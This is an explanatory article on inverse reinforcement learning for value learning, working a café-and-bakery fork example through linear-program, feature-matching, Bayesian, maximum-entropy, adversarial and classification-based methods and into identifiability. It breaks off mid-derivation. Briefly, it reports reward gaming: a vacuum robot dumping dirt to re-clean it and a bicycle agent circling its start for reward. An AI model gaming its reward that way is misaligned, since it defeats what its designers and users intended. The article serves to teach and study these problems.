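# Inferring the preferences of a reinforcement-learning agent by inverse reinforcement learning, and the limits for value learning

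## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why would an AI use it to learn what someone wants?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer supplies a reward and an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer, usually an AI system, starts from an agent's behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it. The observed agent may be a person, an animal or another AI system, and many papers call it the expert or the demonstrator. IRL matters for AI safety because an AI that could infer people's wants from their actions would not need anyone to write those wants down first.

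### A fork with a café and a bakery

Suppose a person comes to the same fork in the road every morning. Turning left takes them straight to a café, which is worth rA to them. Turning right gives them nothing at first, then takes them to a bakery one step later, which is worth rB.

The places in this example are *states*, and turning left or right is an *action*. A *transition* is the change of state that follows an action, and it may involve chance. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state, for how good it is for the agent. The *discount factor*, here 0.9, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so the bakery is worth 0.9 × rB from the fork. A *policy* specifies the action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. States, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount factor make up a Markov decision process. "Markov"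 means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

The *action value*, Q, ties these together. It is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. In general, Q is the immediate reward plus the discount factor times the best Q available in the next state, averaged over the states that might come next. At the fork this is short:

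Q(fork, left) = rA

Q(fork, right) = 0 + 0.9 × rB

If the café is worth 1 and the bakery 2, the two values are 1 and 1.8, and the optimal policy is to turn right.

*Regret* is the reward lost by following one policy instead of the best one. Someone who always turns left has a regret of 0.8 per morning, and someone who tosses a coin has 0.4.

Real people do sometimes turn the wrong way, and an observer who took them for perfect optimisers would have to throw out the right answer after a single slip. A common remedy is to assume that the agent is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that it chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

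P(action) = exp(β × Q(action)) / sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. With values of 1 for left and 1.8 for right, the person chooses at random when β is 0, turns right on 69% of mornings when β is 1, and turns right on 98% when β is 5. Mistakes that lose more value are rarer. If the bakery were worth 4 and β were 1, the person would turn left on only about 7% of mornings, compared with 31% when it is worth 2.

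### The inverse problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in an abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). An observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the agent's body and physical surroundings. From these, the observer must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) formalised the problem using Markov decision processes and gave the first algorithms for solving it. They described the problem as extracting a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior".

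An observer who sees the person turn right at the fork every morning, and assumes that they act optimally, can conclude that 0.9 × rB is at least as large as rA. The bakery must then be worth at least a ninth more than the café. This conclusion depends on the assumption as well as the data, since an observer who believed that the person was trying to avoid nice places would conclude the opposite from the same walks.

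An observer's *behavioural model* is its assumption about how an agent's reward function produces its policy. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) list three models that are common in the literature: optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy. Under maximal causal entropy, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Algorithms differ in how they search for a reward function that fits the observed behaviour, but each needs a behavioural model before it can start.

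Ng and Russell had two motives, one scientific and one practical. On the scientific side, a biologist may know that a foraging bee trades nectar against effort and danger without knowing how much weight each carries. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as the standard examples. On the practical side, a machine could learn a skilled task by watching an expert, which researchers call apprenticeship learning. The best-known early success was in apprenticeship learning. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) recounts how researchers used recordings to infer an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used ordinary reinforcement learning on the inferred reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

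### Two meanings of "reinforcement learner"

The statement that IRL treats the observed agent as a reinforcement learner is ambiguous. "Reinforcement learner" can mean an agent that is no longer learning and whose settled policy is optimal, or nearly so, for some reward. It can also mean an agent that is still learning how to get reward, so its policy keeps changing. The name *learning agent* is best kept for the second kind.

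Standard IRL assumes that the agent has finished learning. Ng and Russell's problem statement assumes optimal behaviour, and Skalse and Abate note that the field typically describes behaviour by a stationary policy, meaning one that does not change over time. These assumptions are slightly at odds with the scientific motive for IRL, because Ng and Russell hoped to use reinforcement learning as a model of "human and animal learning" (quoted in Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*), and an animal that is still learning does not yet behave optimally.

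At the fork, a newcomer to the town who has never tried the bakery may turn left to the café every day for a week. An observer who assumes the newcomer already acts optimally will conclude that the newcomer prefers the café, though the newcomer would prefer the bakery after trying it. Rawat and Rust point out that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from experience, is only guaranteed to find the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, including the bad ones. Unless that exploration fades, the policy the agent follows while learning is necessarily suboptimal. An observer of a learning agent therefore needs a behavioural model that does not assume optimality.

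### Why value learning took it up

*Value learning* means having an AI find out what people want and act on that, instead of pursuing a fixed objective that someone wrote in advance. One reason to do this is that written objectives tend to produce bad results.

For some tasks the reward is obvious. In chess it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and reinforcement learning on that reward alone has produced superhuman play. Tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg have no obvious reward. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might give +1 for each action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the car it must merge behind, and −1 for each action that widens the difference. This reward captures one part of a good merge but omits the distance to the cars in front and behind, so the designer adds terms and adjusts weights by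 trial and error.

An incomplete reward can also encourage behaviour that defeats its purpose. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt. Its optimal policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. The paper compares the designer to King Midas, who got exactly what he had asked for. Learning from behaviour looks like a way round the problem, since behaviour is plentiful and people constantly make trade-offs that they could not put into numbers. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the most ambitious version, in which an AI would learn a representation of human preferences from raw observations of what people do.

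The usual reason for inferring a reward function, rather than just copying what people do, is that it can guide action in situations where there is nothing to copy. Suppose roadworks put the bakery seven steps from the fork. Its discounted value falls to 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96, which is less than the café's 1. An AI that had copied the rule "turn right" would take the person on a long walk they no longer want, while one that had inferred the two rewards could recompute and turn left. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the general point that a small change in the environment may make a copied policy useless, while the reward function usually still applies.

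Economists have used the same reasoning for decades, which they call dynamic discrete choice. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data give almost no direct evidence of what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed how the market would settle under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on cars with a higher one on fuel could leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. There were no data from a low-tax Denmark to check this forecast against, so its accuracy depends on how well the preferences were inferred. The largest published application of IRL itself that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips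 and reported a 16 to 24% improvement in the quality of route recommendations.

### The same inference in RLHF

Developers of chat systems already use a close relative of IRL. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. The developers fit a reward model to those judgments, then train the AI by reinforcement learning on that reward. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) gives the formula from the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues that established the method: the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))). This is the Bradley–Terry model from statistics. It is also the Boltzmann rule for two options, with total reward R in place of Q and β set to 1.

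Like IRL, RLHF relies on a model of behaviour, in this case how people judge, but the two use different evidence. An RLHF rater chooses between two finished outputs when asked, while an IRL observer watches an agent pursue its own goals over many steps and must account for what the agent expected to happen later.

### Predicting, imitating and serving

Whether IRL has worked depends on what the observer wanted the reward function for, because an inferred reward can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

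The least demanding use of IRL is to predict what an agent will do in familiar conditions. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues applied IRL to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in data they had held back. Such predictions can also be used against the agent. Arora and Doshi's list of applications includes getting past a perimeter patrol by learning the patrollers' preferences and route.

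An observer may instead want to imitate the agent by doing the same task, such as flying a helicopter, about as well. This does not require the true reward either. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm would perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it might never recover that function.

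Value learning requires more than imitation does. The inferred reward must match what the person wants, because the AI has to serve them in situations that neither has met before. Skalse and Abate (2024) make the same distinction in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they say that inferring the real preferences is crucial for understanding someone's motives but not fundamentally important for imitation.

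The fork shows how much these standards can differ. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the café and 2 for the bakery, but an observer infers 1 and 1.2. At the ordinary fork, the observer still expects a right turn, because 0.9 × 1.2 is 1.08, which is more than 1. If the person acts optimally, the observer predicts and imitates them perfectly, so the error goes unnoticed. If the bakery is instead three steps away, its true discounted value is about 1.46 and the person would still want to go there, but the observer computes 0.87 and takes them to the café, with a regret of 0.46.

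The standards also differ in how they treat mistakes. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1, they turn left on 31% of mornings even though they prefer the bakery. A good predictor has to foresee those wrong turns, and a faithful imitator will reproduce them. An AI that serves the person should avoid them, which requires telling mistakes from preferences.

Regret is the natural measure of how well an AI serves someone. Arora and Doshi use a closely related measure, the difference in value between the agent's own policy and the policy derived from the inferred reward, with both scored by the true reward function. They prefer it to counting the states in which the two policies disagree, because a single wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. Computing it requires the true reward, which is available to a researcher in a simulation but not to an AI learning from a real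 person.

Serving someone also differs from sharing their goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches a person in the morning and correctly infers that the person wants coffee. The robot should not start wanting coffee for itself. In their formulation, the robot's objective from the start is to maximize the person's reward. It does not know at first what that reward is, and it learns this by watching the person.

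## How does it recover a reward function from behaviour?

Many reward functions usually fit an agent's behaviour equally well, so an IRL method needs both a behavioural model and a rule for choosing among those functions. The main methods differ in both, enough to change where an AI would take the person at the fork.

### Inequalities and a linear program

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the strictest assumption, that the agent's policy is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) give the full derivation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*.

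Write the rewards as a list r, with one number per state. Let P* be the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy, in which each row gives the chances of moving from one state to every other. The value v of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next:

v = r + γ P* v, which rearranges to v = (I − γP*)⁻¹ r

Here γ is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. Now let Pa be the transition table for some other action a. The observed policy is optimal exactly when switching once to another action never leads anywhere better:

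(P* − Pa)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0, in every state and for every other action a

At the fork, this gives the same inequality as before, 0.9 × rB − rA ≥ 0. Everything in the formula except r is a known number, so each condition is a linear inequality in the rewards. A computer can quickly check or solve very large sets of these inequalities.

However, a reward of zero in every state satisfies all of these inequalities, because 0 ≥ 0. So does any other constant reward. When the reward is the same everywhere, no action is better than another, so any behaviour is optimal.

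Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences about what a sensible reward looks like. The first is that the observed action should beat the next best action by as wide a margin as possible, summed over all states. The second is that rewards should be small, and zero in most states. Together they give an optimisation problem:

maximise: (sum over states of the observed action's value minus the best alternative's value) − λ × (sum over states of |r|)

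subject to: the inequalities above, and no reward larger than a fixed bound in either direction

The number λ sets the weight of the second preference. The optimization problem is a linear program, and reliable solvers for linear programs have existed for decades.

Solving it at the fork shows how much the answer depends on the two preferences. Suppose the observer knows that only the café and the bakery carry reward, and bounds both rewards between −1 and 1. If λ is below 0.9, the solution is 1 for the bakery and −1 for the café. The café becomes a place to avoid, though nothing in the person's walks suggests that they dislike it. If λ is between 0.9 and 1, the café is still −1 and the bakery drops to 0. Above 1, both are 0. Zhu and colleagues prove that a threshold of this kind always exists, and they suggest searching for a λ just below it to get the simplest reward that isn't zero. At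 the fork, that reward implies that the person has no interest in the bakery and turns right to avoid the café.

An observer who knows that neither place is unpleasant can require rewards of at least zero, which makes the café's inferred reward 0 instead of −1. This is more believable but still no basis for serving the person, because an AI with this reward would keep walking them to the bakery even when roadworks put it seven steps away.

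The same program can do well in a larger problem, where many states constrain one another. Zhu and colleagues ran it on a 16 × 16 grid in which each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. It took 1.65 seconds on a desktop processor. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match in direction and a random guess scores about 0. The best action under the recovered reward matched the true best action in 94% of states. However, the observer had the complete optimal policy, which nobody has for a real person.

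Recovering a reward is harder when no single reward makes the behaviour optimal. An animal in an experiment, for example, may chase one subgoal and then another, reversing its earlier choices. Zhu and colleagues note that the program is then likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. They instead divide the record into stretches, at points someone has to choose, and infer a separate reward for each. The behaviour then has to be optimal only within each stretch, and only in the states the agent visited.

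### Matching what the agent visits

Observers usually have a record of only some trips, and there may be far too many states to give each its own reward. Ng and Russell's third algorithm therefore describes states by their *features*, measurable properties such as a car's speed or lane. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, with only the weights unknown. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes the procedure as a loop: guess some weights, find the best policy for them, look for new weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far, and repeat.

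Abbeel and Ng kept this loop but gave it a different target. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy depends only on how much of each feature the policy can expect to collect, discounted for delay. They call these totals the policy's *feature expectations*, μ:

value of a policy = w · μ, where w is the list of weights

The fork has two features, "at the café" and "at the bakery". Always turning left gives μ = (1, 0), and always turning right gives μ = (0, 0.9). A person who turns right on 80 mornings out of 100 has μ = (0.2, 0.72).

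If the observer can find a policy whose feature expectations are within a small distance ε of the person's, then the two policies differ in value by at most ε under any weights of bounded size. That includes the true weights, which is why Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds even if the observer never finds them. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the person beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin.
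3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights.
5. Compute its feature expectations, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

At the fork, the loop starts with the policy "always left". The weights that most favour the person over this policy are about −0.74 for the café and 0.67 for the bakery. The best policy for those weights is "always right", which the loop adds to the collection. The person's record is an exact mixture of these two policies, so no weights make the person better than both. The margin is therefore zero, and the loop stops. The observer can match the person by turning left on a random 20% of mornings and right on the rest, which copies the person's lapses along with their habits. Abbeel and Ng also allow a human designer to choose a policy from the collection, and a designer who knew the person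 would pick "always right".

The weights don't help with that choice. When the loop stops at the fork, the only weights that fit either make the two turns equally good or are zero for both. An observer who took these weights for the person's preferences would conclude that the person doesn't mind which way they go.

Abbeel and Ng's method assumes that the expert is worth matching, but not that the expert is optimal. They proved that their algorithm ends after a limited number of rounds, and that the number of recorded demonstrations it needs grows with the number of features, not the number of states. This made IRL practical for tasks with very many states, such as driving.

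### What 80 right turns in 100 imply

The 20 left turns are hard to explain if the agent is assumed to be optimal. A perfect optimiser would mix the two turns only if they were worth exactly the same, which would put the bakery at 1.11 if the café is worth 1. An observer who discards the left turns as noise has only the inequality, which holds whether the bakery is worth 1.11 or 1,000.

The Boltzmann rule turns the same left turns into evidence. Under that rule, the odds of turning right depend only on β and the difference between the two action values:

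P(right) / P(left) = exp(β × (0.9 × rB − rA))

The observed odds are 80 to 20, or 4. Taking logarithms of both sides gives β × (0.9 × rB − rA) = ln 4 = 1.386. If β is 1 and the café is worth 1, then the bakery is worth 2.386 / 0.9, or about 2.65. The extra information that turns the inequality into an equation comes entirely from how often the person goes the other way.

It also comes from β, which the observer had to assume. The table shows the reward inferred for the bakery at several values of β, with the café's reward fixed at 1. It also shows where an AI using the inferred rewards would take the person if the bakery were seven steps away, as in the roadworks example.

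| Assumed β | 0.9 × rB − rA | Inferred rB | Bakery's value from seven steps away | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 4.19 | 2.00 | Bakery |
| 1 | 1.39 | 2.65 | 1.27 | Bakery |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.88 | 0.90 | Café |
| 5 | 0.28 | 1.42 | 0.68 | Café |

An observer who thinks the person is careless takes 80% as a sign of a strong preference, since noise would have hidden a weak one, while an observer who thinks the person is careful takes it as a near tie. This assumption matters more than chance variation over 100 mornings. With β fixed at 1, a 95% confidence interval for the bakery's value runs from about 2.1 to 3.2. Watching for more mornings would narrow that interval but would not show which row of the table is correct.

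The example also sets the café's value to 1 by convention. The agent's choices determine only the difference between the two action values, so the observer needs another source for the café's value.

### A probability for every reward

An exact fit to the odds works when there are 100 mornings of data. Five mornings with one left turn would still give an answer of 2.65, but on little evidence. If the person turned right every time, the best-fitting reward for the bakery would be infinite.

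Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by asking for a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer. The observer starts with a *prior*, which states how plausible each reward function was before any observation. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed actions if that reward function were the true one, and Ramachandran and Amir use the Boltzmann rule for it, multiplying together the probabilities of all the actions seen. Bayes' theorem then gives the *posterior*:

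P(reward | behaviour) is proportional to P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

Suppose the observer at the fork, with β and the café's value both set to 1, initially considers bakery values of 2 and 2.65 equally plausible. After the person turns right four times and left once, 2.65 is only 1.17 times as probable as 2. After 80 right turns and 20 left turns, it is more than 20 times as probable. With little data, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, which also keeps the bakery's estimated value finite when the person never turns left.

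The observer can use the prior to include what they know about the kind of task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that favours rewards near zero when most states probably don't matter, and one with peaks at both ends of the range when only a few states are goals. For a dungeon adventure game, they used a prior in which similar states tend to have similar rewards, because whether a door is locked makes no difference once the player has the treasure.

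The same framework covers the linear program from 2000. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the agent's policy is optimal and completely known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. Ng and Russell's preference for small, sparse rewards was, in effect, a belief about what agents want. Ramachandran and Amir preferred to report the average of the posterior, because the tallest peak poorly represents a distribution with several separate peaks. They also showed that an observer who wants to act well across all the rewards it considers possible can follow the best policy for the average reward.

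Computing that average exactly is infeasible for all but tiny problems, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, estimates it by random sampling. It starts with an arbitrary reward function and its optimal policy. At each step, it proposes a small change to one of the rewards, checks whether the policy is still optimal, and repairs it if not. It then accepts or rejects the change with a probability that depends on how well the new reward function explains the behaviour. After many steps, the reward functions it has visited form a fair sample of the posterior. The sampling is feasible because checking the old policy takes much less computation than solving the whole decision problem again for every proposal.

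The Bayesian method does not assume that the agent is optimal, but it does assume that the agent is trying to maximise its reward, is not exploring, and has a policy that does not change over time. Ramachandran and Amir give the example of an agent that has learned its policy by reinforcement learning. They tested the method on two imperfect agents in randomly generated environments of 10 to 1,000 states. One agent had learned by Q-learning, with the learning rate set so that it came close to the optimal policy without reaching it, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered both the rewards and a good policy with substantially less error than the method from 2000. However, the older method assumes an optimal agent, and neither of these agents was optimal.

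### Spreading probability over whole paths

When the Boltzmann rule is applied one action at a time, it can assign different probabilities to equally good routes if some choices lead to more options than others. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with three equally good routes from A to B. One leaves A on its own road, while the other two share a road out of A and separate later. A driver who picks at random between the two roads out of A, and again at the junction, takes the first route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. An observer who relies on this model will mistake an effect of the street layout for a preference.

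Ziebart and colleagues assigned probabilities to whole paths instead:

P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

Here f lists the path's *feature counts* (such as miles of motorway and number of left turns), θ lists the reward weights, and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, so each of the three routes has probability 1/3.

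The formula follows from a principle rather than a theory of how drivers think. Abbeel and Ng's matching condition allows many mixtures of behaviour, and they gave no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the most *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Any other distribution that matched the feature counts would favour some paths over others without any basis in the features.

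To find the weights, the observer maximises the probability of the observed paths by repeated small adjustments. The direction of each adjustment, called the gradient, has a simple form:

gradient = feature counts in the demonstrations − feature counts the current weights predict

The fork has only two paths, so the path formula agrees with the Boltzmann rule here, and the observer can use it with β and the café's value both set to 1. Suppose the observer first guesses a value of 2 for the bakery. The model then predicts right turns on 69% of mornings, but the person turns right on 80%. Each bakery visit counts as 0.9 because of the delay, so the demonstrations average 0.72 per morning and the model predicts 0.62. The gradient is the difference, about +0.1, so the observer raises the bakery's value. If the first guess were 4, the model would predict 93% and the gradient would be about −0.12.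 The adjustments stop at 2.65, where the model predicts the observed 80%.

When each action has only one possible outcome, this climb cannot get stuck on a false peak. At the top, predicted and demonstrated feature counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee carries over. The observer does not need to list every path through the city, of which there are far too many. One calculation works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths ahead of each junction, and gives the probability of each turn. A second works forwards from the start and gives the expected number of visits to each road. When outcomes are uncertain, the path formula is only an approximation, which Ziebart and colleagues justify by assuming that chance has little effect on what the agent chooses.

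They built the method to model taxi drivers. They collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The road network had over 300,000 states, one for each stretch of road, and 900,000 actions, one for each possible move at an intersection. They described each route by 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. They discarded about 30% of the roughly 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They then fitted the weights to a fifth of the rest and tested the model on the other 7,403 trips. For each test trip, they gave the model the start and end points, and it predicted the route.

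| Model | Average share of the route's distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning, a relative of Abbeel and Ng's method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann rule, one action at a time | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The "nearly 80%" often cited from this study is the average share of distance in the last row. The model got almost the entire route right on only about half of the trips. A rule with no learned preferences, "take the fastest road", came within seven points of the model on the first measure, so most of the model's correct predictions could be made by assuming that taxi drivers want to save time. As far as Ziebart and colleagues knew in 2008, this was the largest IRL problem anyone had attempted. The Google Maps system now fits its reward to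 thousands of times as many trips.

### Noise or unseen reasons

Later maximum-entropy methods usually work step by step, add a bonus for randomness in each choice, and handle chance outcomes correctly. They replace the highest Q in the next state with a softened maximum, the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the actions available there. A junction that leads to two equally good routes is then worth ln 2 more than if it led to only one, which gives each of the three routes from A to B a third of the traffic.

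Economists derived the same equations from different assumptions. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent makes no mistakes. Each time it chooses, every option carries a small bonus or penalty that the observer can't see, and the agent takes whichever option is best once these are included. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the hidden bonuses follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the two models predict identical behaviour from the same reward function, so an observer can't tell them apart however many choices are recorded.

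This is harmless when the aim is prediction. But an AI that serves the person at the fork needs to know why they turned left 20 times, and the inferred bakery value is 2.65 whatever the reason. If those turns were mistakes, the AI should take the person to the bakery on those mornings too, but if the person wanted coffee on those days, it should go left with them.

### Neural networks and the adversarial method

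All the methods so far rely on someone to list the states or choose the features, and most of them must solve a planning problem again and again. Neither is practical for a robot that sees through a camera. Neural networks can learn their own features, and sampling can stand in for exact planning. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two by setting a policy against a classifier:

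1. Collect recordings of the expert.
2. Run the current policy and record what it does.
3. Train a neural network, the *discriminator*, to tell the expert's recordings from the policy's. Its output D is the probability that a given step came from the expert.
4. Give the policy a reward of log D − log(1 − D), which is high for steps that look like the expert's.
5. Improve the policy on that reward with any reinforcement-learning method, and return to step 2.

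If training succeeds completely, the policy behaves like the expert and the discriminator D equals one half everywhere, which makes the reward in step 4 zero. The useful information is in a learned score inside the discriminator. Fu and colleagues build D from this score and the policy's probability of taking the action, so that D equals one half only when the exponential of the score equals that probability. Kang points out that the score must then equal the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking the action.

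For the person at the fork, the scores would be ln 0.8 = −0.22 for right and ln 0.2 = −1.61 for left. They differ by 1.386, the same as the result from counting turns. The neural network extends the calculation to environments where counting is impossible, but it gets no more information from the choices than the simpler methods did.

The method must still split the score into a part that belongs to the reward itself and a part that reflects future rewards. Fu and colleagues do this by making the reward depend on the state alone. They proved that a reward function must have this form to produce the right behaviour under any environment dynamics. According to Kang, the split also requires that the true reward depend on the state alone, that actions have deterministic outcomes, and that training reach its ideal end point. Adversarial training often doesn't reach that point, since it can oscillate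 or settle on a policy that reproduces only part of the expert's behaviour. It also needs a live environment or a simulator in which to run the policy.

Two well-known related methods are designed for only part of the goal. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses the same contest only to copy the expert. Its discriminator compares how often the expert and the policy visit each state and action, and Kang stresses that this ratio is not a reward. IQ-Learn (Garg and colleagues, 2021) learns action values directly, without the contest, and then computes the reward that would produce them. Many such rewards fit equally well, and a penalty on large rewards selects one, much as λ did in the linear program.

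### Classification, then regression

If the discriminator learns only the logarithms of the expert's action probabilities, an observer could estimate those directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) builds a method on this observation. It starts from a trivial solution in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. Under the maximum-entropy model, this reward explains the behaviour perfectly even if the agent cares only about the action itself, such as turning right at the fork, and not about what happens later.

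This reward is good enough for some purposes. The paper proves that it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. It fails when the environment changes. After the roadworks, it still favours going right because it does not depend on the bakery.

To get a reward that refers to the bakery, the observer must supply a fact from outside the data, which the paper calls a *normalisation*. It can be the reward of one reference action in each state, such as zero for doing nothing, or the average reward over the actions in a state. The method, GenPQR, then has two stages:

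1. *Classification.* Train any classifier that gives probabilities to predict the agent's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its predictions.
2. *Regression.* Treat those logarithms, minus the known rewards, as if they were rewards, and estimate the long-run value of each action under the reference behaviour. This takes a series of ordinary regressions, each using the previous one's estimates for the next state. Subtracting the reference action's value from every other action's value, and adding back the known reward, gives the answer.

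At the fork, the observer might know that turning right brings no reward in itself and that the bakery is worth 2.65. The classifier supplies the log-probabilities of the two choices, ln 0.8 and ln 0.2, which differ by 1.386. The second stage discounts the bakery's value by one step, 0.9 × 2.65 = 2.386, and gives the café a reward of 2.386 − 1.386 = 1. An observer who believed the bakery was worth 5 would get a café reward of 3.11 from the same mornings.

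Standard software can carry out both stages of this procedure, which needs no adversarial training or inner planning loop. In simulations with a known reward, the paper compares GenPQR with DeepPQR, a 2020 method that estimates a key quantity only from the times when the agent took the reference action. With 200 recorded trajectories and a rarely used reference action, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60. With 2,500 trajectories and a commonly used reference action, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. GenPQR's advantage comes from using all of the data, so it is greatest when the reference action is rare. When the number of possible actions rose to 40, DeepPQR's error went above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. All these tests used a synthetic environment whose agent followed the maximum-entropy model exactly.

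Kang and colleagues published another simplification in 2025. It trains a single network to estimate action values that predict the agent's choices and are consistent with the known reward of the reference action. The first requirement determines the relative values of the actions in each state, and the second determines their overall level.

Both methods set β to 1 in advance. GenPQR's output is the reward multiplied by β, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* states that choices alone do not reveal an unknown β. An observer who assumes the wrong β will still rank policies correctly if the environment does not change and the known rewards are all zero. If the known rewards are not zero, like a café worth 1, the error affects every other reward, as in the table of bakeries.

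## How much of the reward can behaviour reveal?

The *identifiability* of a reward function is how far an observer could narrow it down with an exactly correct behavioural model and unlimited time to watch the agent. Any ambiguity that remains is a limit of behaviour as evidence, so no better algorithm can remove it. Under all the standard behavioural models, the reward function is only *partially identifiable*. Some of the remaining ambiguity never matters, and some is harmless until the environment changes.

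### Units and zero points

An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh (2016) proved in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Multiplying only changes the units, like counting in cents instead of dollars, and the agent receives the added constant whatever it does. Amin and Singh call this *representational* ambiguity and treat the alternatives as different ways of representing the same preferences.

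Adding a constant to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged only if the agent goes on collecting the constant forever. Suppose the café and the bakery are both worth 1, so that the person prefers the café by 1 to 0.9. If the morning ended on arrival, an extra 1 per step would make the café worth 2 and the longer walk to the bakery worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the person would prefer the bakery. Rescaling the rewards also changes the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational agent. With β at 1, a person with rewards of 1 and 2 turns right on 69% of mornings, and one with rewards of 2 and 4 does so on 83%. An observer can therefore recover the scale if it already knows β.

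### Potential shaping

A much larger family of changes also leaves behaviour as it was. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its *potential*. Then, for every move from s to a next state s′, add this to the reward:

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied this *potential shaping* in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* as a way to give a learning agent hints without changing which policy is best. Careless hints do change it, as when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away (recounted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Under potential shaping, riding away would cancel the reward gained by riding towards the goal.

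The proof that shaping is safe takes a few lines. Follow any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra terms with the usual discounting:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on. What remains is −Φ(s₀), plus a last term that shrinks to zero as the path goes on. Every path out of s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, whatever the agent does along it:

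shaped Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

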